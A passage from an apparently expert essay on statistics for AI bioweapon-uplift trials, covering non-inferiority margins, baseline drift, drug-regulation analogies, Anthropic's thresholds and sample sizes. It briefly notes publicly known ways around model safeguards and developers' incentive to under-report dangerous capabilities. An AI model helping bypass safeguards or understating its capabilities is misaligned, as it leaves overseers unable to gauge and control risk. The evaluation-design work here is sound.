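The exception was a long virology exercise, where the AI group scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given the human participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this left participants with a reading exercise instead of a hard search. If so, the choice of baseline matters a lot, because uplift is much harder to show against a control group that has the right paper than against one that must find it. The instructions also left out a section by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret.

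Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The table shows two of those three and the set where the novices did not beat the experts.

| Set of questions | Experts | Novices with AI | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% | −5.5 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% | −10.3 points |
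| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% | 7.2 points |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the experts might have done better with more time. Only ten novices answered these questions, so the results may not hold for novices in general.

For tasks like these, the study contradicts the claim that AI "adds little to the internet", since even the lowest plausible uplift more than doubles accuracy. Novices with AI outscored experts on three sets, so a developer could argue that they are "far below experts" only on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Even there, AI models working alone scored 49.2%, well above the experts. A novice who copied a model's answers would probably have beaten the experts too, so the remaining gap reflects how people used the models more than what the models could do.

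Neither claim is dead for physical laboratory work, which these questions don't test.

### Baseline drift

Search results now include AI summaries, so ordinary internet users get AI help whether or not they want it. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use a search tab without the summaries, and Hong and colleagues blocked the summaries. Even if every participant follows such rules, researchers must decide whether the comparison group's internet should include AI. If they block AI, they measure uplift over an internet that fewer people use each year. If they allow it, the baseline rises as search improves, and measured uplift can shrink while novices become more capable.

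Gradual changes in the reference point can hide a large change in what people can do. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor makes the problem worse. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, the margin is 5 percentage points, and each new model raises the success rate by 4 points. If every trial is large enough, every model passes. After five models, the success rate is 25%, five times the original rate. The second model would have failed a comparison with the original 5%, because its total uplift is 8 points.

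Drug researchers call this "biocreep". *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) defines it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that efficacy degrades over time. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example of four successive treatments, each tested only against the one before and each losing another ten percentage points of effectiveness, so the fourth is 40% less effective than the original standard of care. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about stents and artificial valves when manufacturers test each generation only against the last.

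Careful margins may not be enough to prevent treatment effects from degrading. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent this on average.

In misuse studies, the worry is that capability accumulates over successive comparisons, rather than that efficacy erodes as in drug trials. There is also more reason to expect small differences to add up, because developers build each AI model to be more capable than the last, while a new drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may be slightly better or slightly worse than the old one.

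For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. The equivalent for AI is to keep comparing new models with the same no-AI baseline. A trial with three arms (no AI, the previous model and the new model) would show the new model's uplift over both the previous model and no AI, though it would need more participants.

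In Anthropic's results, a new model's uplift looks much smaller when the comparison group uses the previous model instead of only the internet. Participants with Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as people who had only the internet, and participants with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.70 times as high. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives Sonnet 4 an uplift of only 11% over Sonnet 3.7.

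### Complete successes, milestones or graded plans

The number of people who complete the whole task is the most relevant outcome, because a failed attempt at a weapon usually harms nobody. But if the task is so hard that almost everybody fails, this outcome can't distinguish a helpful model from a useless one. In Anthropic's trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and every plan contained at least one critical error. Counting only plans free of critical errors would have given zero in every group, although the average score was 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it.

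Counting milestones, the separate steps of a task, provides more information from the same number of people, which is why some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended it. But small gains on each step can combine into a large gain overall. Suppose a task has five independent steps, and a model raises the success rate on each from 50% to 70%. The chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% (0.5⁵) to 16.8% (0.7⁵), more than fivefold. A trial with a margin of 25 points per step would clear this model on every step. Researchers who use milestones therefore need to work out how large a gain on the whole task their margin would allow.

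Milestones can also show uplift when complete successes don't, for example if a model helps with four steps but nobody can do the fifth. How reassuring this is depends on whether a later model or a hired specialist could supply the missing step.

Graded plans are cheaper, and they let researchers study tasks that nobody is allowed to carry out. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists, who didn't know which plans had involved the model, to score accuracy, completeness and the likelihood of success. Nobody carried out the plans, so the likelihood scores are expert guesses. The study also measured how much the model improved a plan that people had written the day before. No group revised its plans without the model, so the measured uplift includes the benefit of a second day's work. In at least one domain, the results for writing from scratch and for revising were both significant but in opposite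 directions.

A good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which includes practical skill that usually takes years to acquire. In its pilot study, people performed a common but complex laboratory procedure with or without ChatGPT o1, but the study was too small to give statistically significant results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. Passing a non-inferiority test on one of these outcomes therefore doesn't establish non-inferiority on the others.

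### Difference or ratio

The same results can look alarming or trivial depending on whether researchers report the difference between success rates or their ratio. Both hypothetical models below multiply the success rate by five.

| Invented model | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare successes | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 5.0 | 40 |
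| Common successes | 15% | 75% | 5 | 60 points | 17 | 6,000 |

With a margin of 5 percentage points, the first model would easily pass a large enough trial and the second would fail. With a margin set at a risk ratio of 2, both would fail.

The expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the risk difference, so the difference is the more natural measure of harm. But a trial measures the base rate on a proxy task, which may be far easier than the real one. Suppose a model doubles the success rate on a proxy from 15% to 30%, and the true base rate for the dangerous task is 0.1%. The model would raise the real rate to 0.2% if the ratio carries over, but to 15.1% if the difference does. For a much harder task, it is usually more plausible that the ratio carries over, but a trial of the proxy alone can't confirm this.

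Ratios are undefined if nobody in the baseline group succeeds, and a high base rate limits how large they can be. Anthropic's threat analysis treated a fivefold uplift, or a raw gain of 0.8, as creating significant additional risk. The control group in the trial averaged 25%, so the AI arm would have needed 125% to reach the first threshold and 105% to reach the second, which was impossible however dangerous the model was. Anthropic's lower threshold, 2.8 times the control score, was reachable because it required an average of 70%.

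A ratio of graded scores also depends on how the graders award points. If a rubric gave everyone 20 extra points for something trivial, averages of 25 and 63 would become 45 and 83. The difference would still be 38 points, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.8. Differences are therefore safer for graded plans. Gupta and colleagues used a difference and set their threshold as a share of each scale's range.

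Relative and absolute scales can also give different pictures of uplift for skilled attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that state programmes may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. A model that raises a skilled group's success rate from 60% to 75% has a risk ratio of only 1.25 but adds 15 percentage points, while one that raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3% has a ratio of 3 but adds only two points. A risk-ratio margin set for novices could therefore clear the model for skilled attackers, the group most able to use it.

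## Setting and justifying the margin

The invented trial of graded scores had an upper bound of 9.6 points, so it passed with a margin of 10 points but would have failed with a margin of 9. No analysis of the data can settle which margin is right, because a margin expresses how much extra danger people will accept. Researchers can justify a margin by working back from a tolerable amount of harm, taking a fraction of some known effect, borrowing a limit from drug regulators or asking experts, but all four methods have serious weaknesses.

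### Working back from tolerable harm

Let U now be the risk ratio, so that U = 1 means no uplift. The extra harm that a model causes in a year is

extra harm = N × p × (U − 1) × H,

where N is the number of serious attempts a year, p is the base rate of success and H is the harm that one success causes. Without the model, attackers cause N × p × H of harm on average. With it they cause U times as much, and the formula is the difference. If a government will tolerate at most T of extra harm a year, the margin is

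U = 1 + T / (N × p × H).

Suppose there are five serious attempts a year, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll without the model is then 50 deaths a year, from about one disaster every 200 years. If the government tolerates 25 extra expected deaths a year, the margin is a ratio of 1.5.

The formula also gives the extra harm that any margin stated as a ratio allows. A margin of 2.8 allows extra harm equal to 1.8 times the existing harm, which is 90 expected deaths a year here, and a margin of 5 allows 200.

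The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one input from the invented case and keeps the tolerance at 25 deaths.

| Invented change to the inputs | Expected deaths a year without the model | Margin for U |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.5 |
| One attempt a year | 10 | 3.5 |
| 50 attempts a year | 500 | 1.05 |
| Base rate of 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Base rate of 1 in 100 | 500 | 1.05 |
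| 1,000 deaths per success | 5 | 6 |
| 1 million deaths per success | 5,000 | 1.005 |

Nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of ten. The margin would be 1.0005 if all three were ten times higher and 501 if all three were ten times lower.

The formula so far assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. If it also multiplies the number of attempts by k, the extra harm becomes N × p × H × (k × U − 1), and the margin in the invented case falls to 1.5/k. With 20% more attempts, the margin is 1.25. With 50% more, it is 1, so the new attempts alone would cause all the extra harm we are willing to tolerate, even if the model gives no uplift. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because people whom a chatbot encourages to try may be less able than those who would have tried anyway. An uplift trial can't measure k, since the researchers recruit the participants and tell them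 what to attempt.

The researchers then have to convert the margin to the scale of the trial. Suppose the task has five independent steps and novices succeed at each half the time. A margin of 1.5 for the whole task allows each step to improve by a factor of 1.5^(1/5), or 1.084, so the success rate per step may rise only from 50% to about 54%. A margin set as a risk difference can be too small for any uplift trial to detect. In the invented case it is 0.05 percentage points, or five extra successes in 10,000 attempts. Its advantage is that the formula reduces to T / (N × H), which doesn't require the base rate.

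Anthropic has doubted that anyone can do this calculation properly. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that nobody can quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics, and that confident estimates of the expected damage are not currently feasible. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the number of potential attackers, and how long they would need a model, among Anthropic's uncertainties. A footnote to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that Anthropic staff disagree about whether they can meaningfully estimate the size of the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from the literature on rare catastrophes, where estimates tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends thresholds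 with a margin of safety to allow for the uncertainty.

This criticism is right about precision, since a risk model cannot show that the margin should be 1.5 rather than 2. It is still useful for checking a margin that somebody else proposes. For instance, if the tolerance is 25 additional expected deaths a year, a developer who wants a margin of 2.8 must believe that such attacks currently cause fewer than 14 expected deaths a year (25/1.8), and other people can dispute that belief.

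### A fraction of an expert's help

Drug regulators usually base the margin on the effect of the standard drug. The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect the standard drug can be relied on to have, and regulators usually take it from older placebo-controlled trials, using the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. M2 is the largest loss of that effect doctors would accept, and it is often half of M1.

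Suppose a standard drug prevents between two and four deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. M1 is then two deaths per 100, and M2 is half that, or one. A new drug passes if its trial rules out more than one extra death per 100 compared with the standard drug, so its patients should still do better than if they had gone untreated. The FDA uses half partly because ruling out a smaller loss can take an impossibly large trial.

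For misuse, the known effect could be that of an expert tutor. In a hypothetical earlier study, 5% of 100 novices with only the internet completed a proxy task, against 35% of 100 novices coached by an expert. The tutor added 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 40. To be cautious, M1 is set at the lower end, 20 points, and M2 at half of that, 10 points. A model would pass if the upper bound on its uplift were below 10 points, so a passing model could still raise novices' success rate from 5% to nearly 15%.

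A margin of half the expert's effect permits almost a threefold increase in the rate of dangerous success here, even though it sounds moderate. In the drug trial, a margin of half the effect means that patients might lose up to half of a benefit, usually in exchange for something else, such as fewer side effects or a lower price. In the misuse trial, the margin allows entirely new harm, and the people harmed are not the ones who gain from the model.

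A margin set as a fraction of a human tutor's effect also leaves out the number of attempts, which matters as much as the help each attacker gets. A human expert can coach only a few people, while a model can coach anyone who has an account. A model that gave 10,000 would-be attackers half as much help as a tutor could do much more harm than a tutor coaching one attacker.

M1 can still serve as a ceiling on the margin. If the margin were 25 points and a skilled tutor could be relied on to add only 20, even a model as helpful as the tutor could pass as giving "no meaningful uplift". So a tutor study can show that a margin is too large, but not that it is small enough. Including a tutor arm in the same trial also checks whether the trial could have detected uplift.

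### Limits that drug regulators have set

Regulators also set limits on harm itself. Of three well-known examples, the closest to an uplift margin is the limit on cardiovascular risk that the FDA set for new diabetes drugs in December 2008, the year after an analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of events such as heart attacks and strokes was below 1.8. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

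The guidance's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 look like a compromise with what companies could afford, and neither was derived from a tolerable number of heart attacks. By the standard formula, a trial of a harmless drug needs about 122 cardiovascular events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 611 for the same chance at 1.3. The looser limit let patients have a new drug sooner, while companies had to keep studying its cardiovascular risk to meet the tighter one.

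In a hypothetical uplift trial on the same plan, 40 of 400 people in the internet-only arm succeed and 48 of 400 in the AI arm, giving a risk ratio of 1.2 with a 95% interval that reaches 1.78. This result would narrowly allow the developer to release the model, but the regulator would require a larger trial afterward. The plan works for drugs because heart attacks are common enough to count and the FDA can take a drug off the market. With an AI model, no one can wait to count the attacks. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

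In March 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the 2008 guidance. The large trials that companies had run under it had found no new diabetes drug that increased heart attacks and strokes, and some drugs had reduced them. The new draft dropped both ratios and instead asked for a minimum amount of experience with each drug, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure and several hundred patients who already had heart or kidney disease. AI developers can't easily justify a similar change, because each generation of models is more capable than the last, so a run of harmless models is weak evidence about the next one.

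The second limit concerns the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram. Some drugs lengthen it, which occasionally causes a fatal heart rhythm. That rhythm is too rare to show up in a pre-approval trial, so regulators measure the interval instead, much as uplift researchers measure a proxy task. Under international guidance from 2005, the upper bound for the average lengthening must be below 10 milliseconds.

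Regulators justified that number from experience. Drugs that lengthened the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less did not appear to cause the fatal rhythm, and an upper bound of 10 gives reasonable assurance that the true average is no more than about 5. A drug with an estimated lengthening of 3 milliseconds and an upper bound of 7 passes, while one with an estimate of 6 and an upper bound of 11 fails. The studies also test doses well above normal patient doses, for the same reason that uplift researchers test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

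This is the best argued of the three limits and the hardest to copy. Regulators could compare many drugs, some of which had killed people, and see at what point deaths began. No such record exists for AI models with known uplift and known numbers of attacks.

The third limit, 80% to 125% for generic drugs, began as a medical judgement that a 20% difference in the amount of most drugs in the blood would not matter to patients. The upper end is 125% rather than 120% because 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the rule gives the same answer whichever product is the reference. For drugs such as warfarin, where a small error in dose can cause a dangerous bleed, the FDA starts from a narrower range of about 90% to 111%.

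Applied to uplift, the upper limit would be a risk ratio of 1.25, which would allow a base rate of 5% to rise to 6.25%. That number is based on how patients tolerate medicines, so it doesn't justify a margin for AI. The practice of tightening the limit when small differences do serious damage transfers more easily, and it suggests that the margin should be smaller for help with pandemic agents than for help with less destructive weapons.

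### Expert judgement and forecasts

When there is no track record, someone has to set the margin by judgement. The simplest approach is to ask specialists for the smallest uplift that would worry them, but their answers mix what they know about weapons with how much risk they personally accept. They may also repeat a figure they have seen in print.

It is probably better to ask experts to forecast risk at different levels of uplift and leave someone else, such as the government, to decide how much added risk is acceptable. Suppose a panel gives a 1% chance of a large human-caused outbreak over some period if models give novices no uplift, 1.3% if models double novices' success rate, and 1.8% if they triple it. If the government will accept a rise of half a percentage point, the margin is about 2.4 times the novices' unaided success rate. If the more worried members forecast rises twice as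 large, their margin is about 1.8 times. The government can then see how much the disagreement affects the margin, and can choose the more cautious figure.

The weakness of relying on forecasters is that they may be wrong. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected far more successes in the Active Site trial than there were. In that case the result was more reassuring than the forecast, and the researchers found the error within months. An error in a forecast of outbreaks might go unnoticed for decades, or until an outbreak revealed it.

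### The published figures for AI

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Most published margins are therefore Anthropic's.

| Source and date | Figure | What it applies to | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 2.8× or less keeps risk acceptable | Novices' scores on written weapons plans | An unpublished "threat analysis" |
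| Anthropic, May 2025 | 5× or more, or a raw gain of 0.8, creates significant additional risk | The same scores | The same analysis |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | More than 2× is an important signal | PhD-level experts' written virology protocols | Preregistered, without a derivation |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, January 2026 | 5× or more | Planning the size of uplift studies | Given as an example |

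Anthropic said less about its thresholds before May 2025. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described some weapons thresholds as too sensitive to publish, though it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners.

The exactness of 2.8 suggests that it was calculated, and Anthropic says that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. But it has not published the model, its inputs or the level of harm it treated as acceptable. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) found it unclear where the thresholds came from. They accept that some secrecy protects the public, but point out that Anthropic also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

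Anthropic did not say how it would treat an uplift between the two thresholds, such as 3.5. The 2.8 threshold corresponds to the margin for a non-inferiority test and the 5 threshold to the margin for a minimum-effect test, so a result between them supports neither claim.

Anthropic also applied the thresholds, which seem to describe real scenarios, to trials of written plans. It acknowledged that these trials are substantially weaker proxies for real scenarios, but used a similar threshold "to be conservative". This is conservative only if a model helps people more on paper than in practice. That is plausible, because writing a plan doesn't require laboratory skill or materials. But plan scores have a ceiling, while a real success rate of 1 in 1,000 could rise many times over. A model could raise plan scores 2.5 times and the chance of a working weapon by much more, for instance by correcting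 the one mistake that ruins most novices' plans.

Anthropic preregistered a tighter threshold for experts. This fits the risk model, in which a group with a higher base rate needs a smaller ratio, although Anthropic did not give that reason. In the expert trial, Anthropic counted either an uplift above 2× or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important signal. Claude Opus 4.5 gave an uplift of 1.97× and an average of 5.8 failures, so it just missed the first signal. Anthropic compared the point estimate, not the upper confidence bound, with the threshold. In any trial of realistic size, an estimate of 1.97× would have an upper bound above 2×, so the claim of no meaningful uplift would fail a non-inferiority test.

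Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 only as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, and they offer no argument for it. They note that Anthropic uses the same ratio, so the two choices may not be independent. If the ratio on the proxy carried over to real harm, a margin of 5 would allow extra harm of up to four times the existing harm. It should not become the default margin merely because it was published.

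Later documents rely less on numbers like these. In February 2026 Anthropic still listed 2.8× as the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stronger set of safeguards. But it had not run the novice trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, because it now reserves these expensive trials for less capable models whose status is in doubt. The same report says that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that allows scores to rise 2.8-fold. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic's current policy puts less emphasis on whether a model passes a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, it treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons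 and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI and Google have described uplift in words, whereas Anthropic has used ratios. The criterion in OpenAI's framework, as Vaccaro and colleagues quote it, is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to uplift that leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale. This corresponds to the left-hand side of the risk formula, without a value for T. Each company would have to turn its wording into a number before anyone could run a non-inferiority test against it.

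### Can any margin be defended?

Some people will object that no margin is defensible when the harm is a pandemic. In the invented case, a margin of 1.5 means accepting 25 extra expected deaths a year, and the people who might die have not agreed to this. But tolerating no extra harm means setting the margin at U = 1, and a model that adds no uplift would then pass only 5% of the time, by chance.

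The usual reply is that every decision to release a model implies a margin, whether or not anyone writes it down. A developer who releases a model without running a trial accepts a possible uplift of any size. The invented trial of 40 people per arm had a 95% interval that reached a risk ratio of 8.5, so a developer who released the model because that trial showed "no significant difference" would be accepting a possible uplift of more than eightfold.

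A developer can avoid claiming that its model gives no meaningful uplift by assuming that the model is dangerous and relying on safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but it must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic expected that strong, publicly known methods for getting around its safeguards would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and judged the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". It had also declined to read its own policy as requiring safeguards that are 100% effective, partly because, according to its safeguards report, the cost of such measures would be disproportionate to the benefit.

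The reply shows that refusing to name a margin doesn't avoid the moral problem, but a named margin may still be unacceptable, and the objection still has force for the worst harms. If a success could kill a million people, the invented inputs gave a margin of 1.005, and no trial of human volunteers could show that uplift is below that. The developer should conclude that an uplift trial cannot clear the model for that threat, and should rely on safeguards or restrict who can use the model rather than enlarge the margin until a feasible trial can pass.

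The complaint about consent concerns who chooses the margin. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, with input from a range of trusted actors. Raman and colleagues want many parties to provide that input by deliberating together, and they would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than none.

### Who fixes the margin, and when

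The margin must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a developer can set it just above the observed upper bound and always conclude that there is no meaningful uplift, which removes the 5% limit on false reassurance. The invented cases here produced ratios of 1.25, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, each with a plausible argument, and even an honest developer with an upper bound of 2.2 would naturally find the argument for 2.4 the most persuasive.

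Anthropic preregistered a 2× threshold for the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, so readers can see how close the 1.97× result came. Anthropic also called the threshold highly conservative and said it might update it. It can reasonably raise the threshold for the next trial if it explains the change before collecting the data, but the higher threshold can't be used to reinterpret this trial.

Setting a threshold is also not enough unless someone commits to what they will conclude from a result on either side of it. On a separate test of AI research ability, the same model scored 0.604, and a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out the capability. Anthropic still concluded, partly from a survey of 18 staff, that the model lacked the capability. Its policy allows this because it treats thresholds for single tests as reference points. In a non-inferiority test, a result that misses the margin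 is a fail regardless of other evidence.

At Anthropic, one internal team tests the model and another criticises its findings, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide which safeguards the model needs. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities, so evaluations by outside bodies may deserve more trust. The same incentive could lead developers to choose a generous margin, which is harder to detect because it involves no false statement. A drug company may propose a margin, but the regulator can reject it before the trial starts.

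Outsiders face a further difficulty because the inputs to the margin are sensitive. Anthropic withholds details of the threats it has prioritised to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure preregistration service, with restricted access and an independent review of each study's methods before data collection. An institute could hold the confidential threat model, check that the margin follows from it, and publish only the margin and the level of harm it implies.

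It would also help to divide the work of setting the margin. How much extra harm to tolerate is a political question, and a company that profits from the release is badly placed to answer it for everyone else. The number of attackers and their chances of success are factual questions for intelligence and biosecurity specialists, who can disagree openly about the ranges. Researchers can then convert the result into points on a rubric or a difference in success rates. They should do this before they recruit anyone, because the margin determines how many participants they need.

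## How many participants the test needs

The size of a non-inferiority trial depends mainly on the margin, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of participants. It also depends on the base rate, the model's true uplift and the error rates the researchers will accept.

### The two formulas

Let n be the number of people in each arm, p₀ the base rate, and p₁ the success rate that the researchers expect in the AI arm. For a margin Δ stated as a risk difference,

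n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (Δ − D)²

where D is the expected uplift, p₁ − p₀. For a margin M stated as a risk ratio,

n = (zα + zβ)² × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] / (ln M − ln R)²

where R is the expected ratio, p₁/p₀, and ln is the natural logarithm. Li, Quartagno and colleagues (2021), in *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials*, use the same formulas for the case in which the arms do not truly differ.

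zα is the number of standard errors by which the estimate must fall below the margin, which is 1.645 for a one-sided α of 5%. zβ allows for the estimate landing above the true uplift by chance, and is 1.282 for 90% power. The square brackets contain the variance contributed by one participant per arm. The denominator is the squared distance between the margin and the expected true uplift.

The test needs 423 people per arm if the base rate is 6.6%, the margin is 5 percentage points and the model gives no real uplift. The base rate is the success rate of the internet-only arm in the Active Site trial. The formula gives 8.56 × 0.1233 / 0.0025 = 422.3, which is rounded up. The table repeats the calculation for other margins and for models that give some real uplift.

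| Margin | AI arm's success rate at the margin | People per arm if the model adds nothing | If the true ratio is 1.3 | If the true ratio is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11.6% | 423 | 1,316 | 4,470 |
| 10 points | 16.6% | 106 | 187 | 288 |
| 15 points | 21.6% | 47 | 71 | 95 |
| Ratio of 2 | 13.2% | 505 | 1,145 | 2,407 |
| Ratio of 2.8 | 18.5% | 229 | 361 | 512 |
| Ratio of 5 | 33.0% | 94 | 118 | 138 |

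The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had about 55 people per arm. A trial of that size is large enough only for the 15-point margin, which would allow the success rate to more than triple. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls it bad practice to pick an arbitrary margin because a feasible trial can meet it, as a developer might be tempted to do here. The agency would rather companies admit they cannot show what they hoped to.

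The formulas are approximations that work poorly when successes are rare. With 47 people per arm and a base rate of 6.6%, each arm would have about three successes. An exact calculation for that trial gives a risk of false reassurance of about 6%, not the intended 5%. *Sample Size Calculation in Dose Optimization Trials* recommends calculating the sample size from exact binomial probabilities or by simulation, which is sensible for any of the smaller trials in the table.

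### Why ratios need more people

A ratio margin of 2.8 allows the AI arm a success rate of 18.5%, and a difference margin of 15 points allows 21.6%. The limits are fairly close, but the ratio margin needs nearly five times as many people. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* (White, Quartagno and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in a trial of antibiotics for bone infections. The trial's designers expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would accept up to 10%. The trial needed 400 patients per arm if this margin was stated as a difference of 5 points, and 832 if it was stated as a ratio of 2.

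A difference margin of 5 percentage points and a ratio margin of 2 set the same limit only if the base rate is 5%. If the base rate is 3%, the difference margin allows a rate of up to 8%, but the ratio margin allows only 6%. The ratio test needs more data to exclude this stricter limit because the trial has to estimate the base rate from only a few events.

White and colleagues say that researchers may choose the scale that needs the smaller sample if no other consideration decides the choice, but in a misuse trial another consideration usually does. Ratios probably carry over better from an easy proxy task to a much harder real one, so a developer who switches to differences to reduce the sample size should explain why a difference is the right measure of danger.

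### When the base rate is wrong

Researchers have to guess the base rate before the trial. A test with a ratio margin loses power if the true rate is lower than they guessed, and a test with a difference margin loses power if it is higher. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm to finish the core tasks. At that rate, a non-inferiority trial with a ratio margin of 2.8 would need only 70 people per arm. If the true rate were 6.6%, a harmless model would pass that trial 49% of the time instead of 90%. A trial planned for a 6.6% base rate with a margin of 10 percentage points would need 106 people per arm, and its power would be 59% if the true rate were 18.8%.

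The antibiotic trial had this problem. At an interim check, 12.5% of patients were failing treatment instead of the expected 5%, and the investigators widened the margin from 5 points to 7.5 with the agreement of the trial's oversight committees. White and colleagues recommend setting the rule for changing the margin in the protocol beforehand. In their example, the margin changes only if the base rate is more than about two points from its expected value, and the test then uses a stricter threshold of 0.75%. Even so, the risk of wrongly passing the test could reach 4.7% instead of the usual 2.5%. For a misuse trial, a larger pilot study is probably safer than a movable margin.

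### When the model gives some uplift

Planning for zero uplift is optimistic. When Hong and colleagues pooled all their tasks, they estimated that the models had multiplied success by about 1.3 to 1.4, though with wide uncertainty. If the true ratio is 1.3 and the margin is 2, the trial needs 1,145 people per arm, compared with 505 if the model adds nothing. A developer who recruited only 505 per arm would then have a 62% chance of passing. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns drug companies of the same problem with drugs that are slightly worse than the standard treatment.

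The models have also improved since that trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models were more accurate. Researchers planning a trial today should probably assume a true ratio above 1.3. As that ratio approaches the margin, the required number of participants grows without limit. A developer who expects an uplift of 1.5 and has a margin of 2 would do better to spend the money on safeguards than on recruiting the 4,800 volunteers the test would need.

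### Choosing α and power

In a non-inferiority trial, α is the risk of passing a harmful model and power is the chance of passing a harmless one. The table gives the number of participants needed per arm, assuming a ratio margin of 2, a base rate of 6.6% and a model that gives no uplift.

| Risk of false reassurance (α) | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 365 | 505 | 638 |
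| 2.5% | 463 | 619 | 766 |
| 0.5% | 688 | 877 | 1,050 |

At 90% power, a test needs 74% more participants to cut the risk of false reassurance from 5% to 0.5%. The larger sample is worth it if the harm could be a pandemic. Halving the margin would require a much larger increase.

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency both use a one-sided α of 2.5% for drugs. The FDA's reason is that wrongly declaring a drug effective harms public health. This argument applies at least as strongly to dangerous AI models, so there is no obvious reason for a misuse trial to use a looser standard.

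*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets α at 0.5% for novel causal claims. A threshold this strict, like a Bonferroni correction, makes false reassurance more likely in a superiority trial of misuse and less likely in a non-inferiority trial.

Low power mostly hurts the developer, but it also makes a pass less trustworthy. Suppose that developers test 100 harmless models and 100 whose uplift is exactly at the margin. At an α of 5%, about five of the models at the margin pass. If the trials have 90% power, about 90 harmless models pass too, and about one pass in 19 is wrong. If they have 20% power, only about 20 harmless models pass, and about one pass in five is wrong.

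### Detecting uplift and excluding it

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift, with α at 5%. They take both percentages from Registered Reports, a format in which journals review a study's plan before anyone collects the data. In their design, α limits the risk of a false alarm, and 95% power leaves a 5% risk of missing a dangerous model. In a non-inferiority trial, α instead limits the risk of passing a dangerous model, and power determines the risk of failing to clear a safe one.

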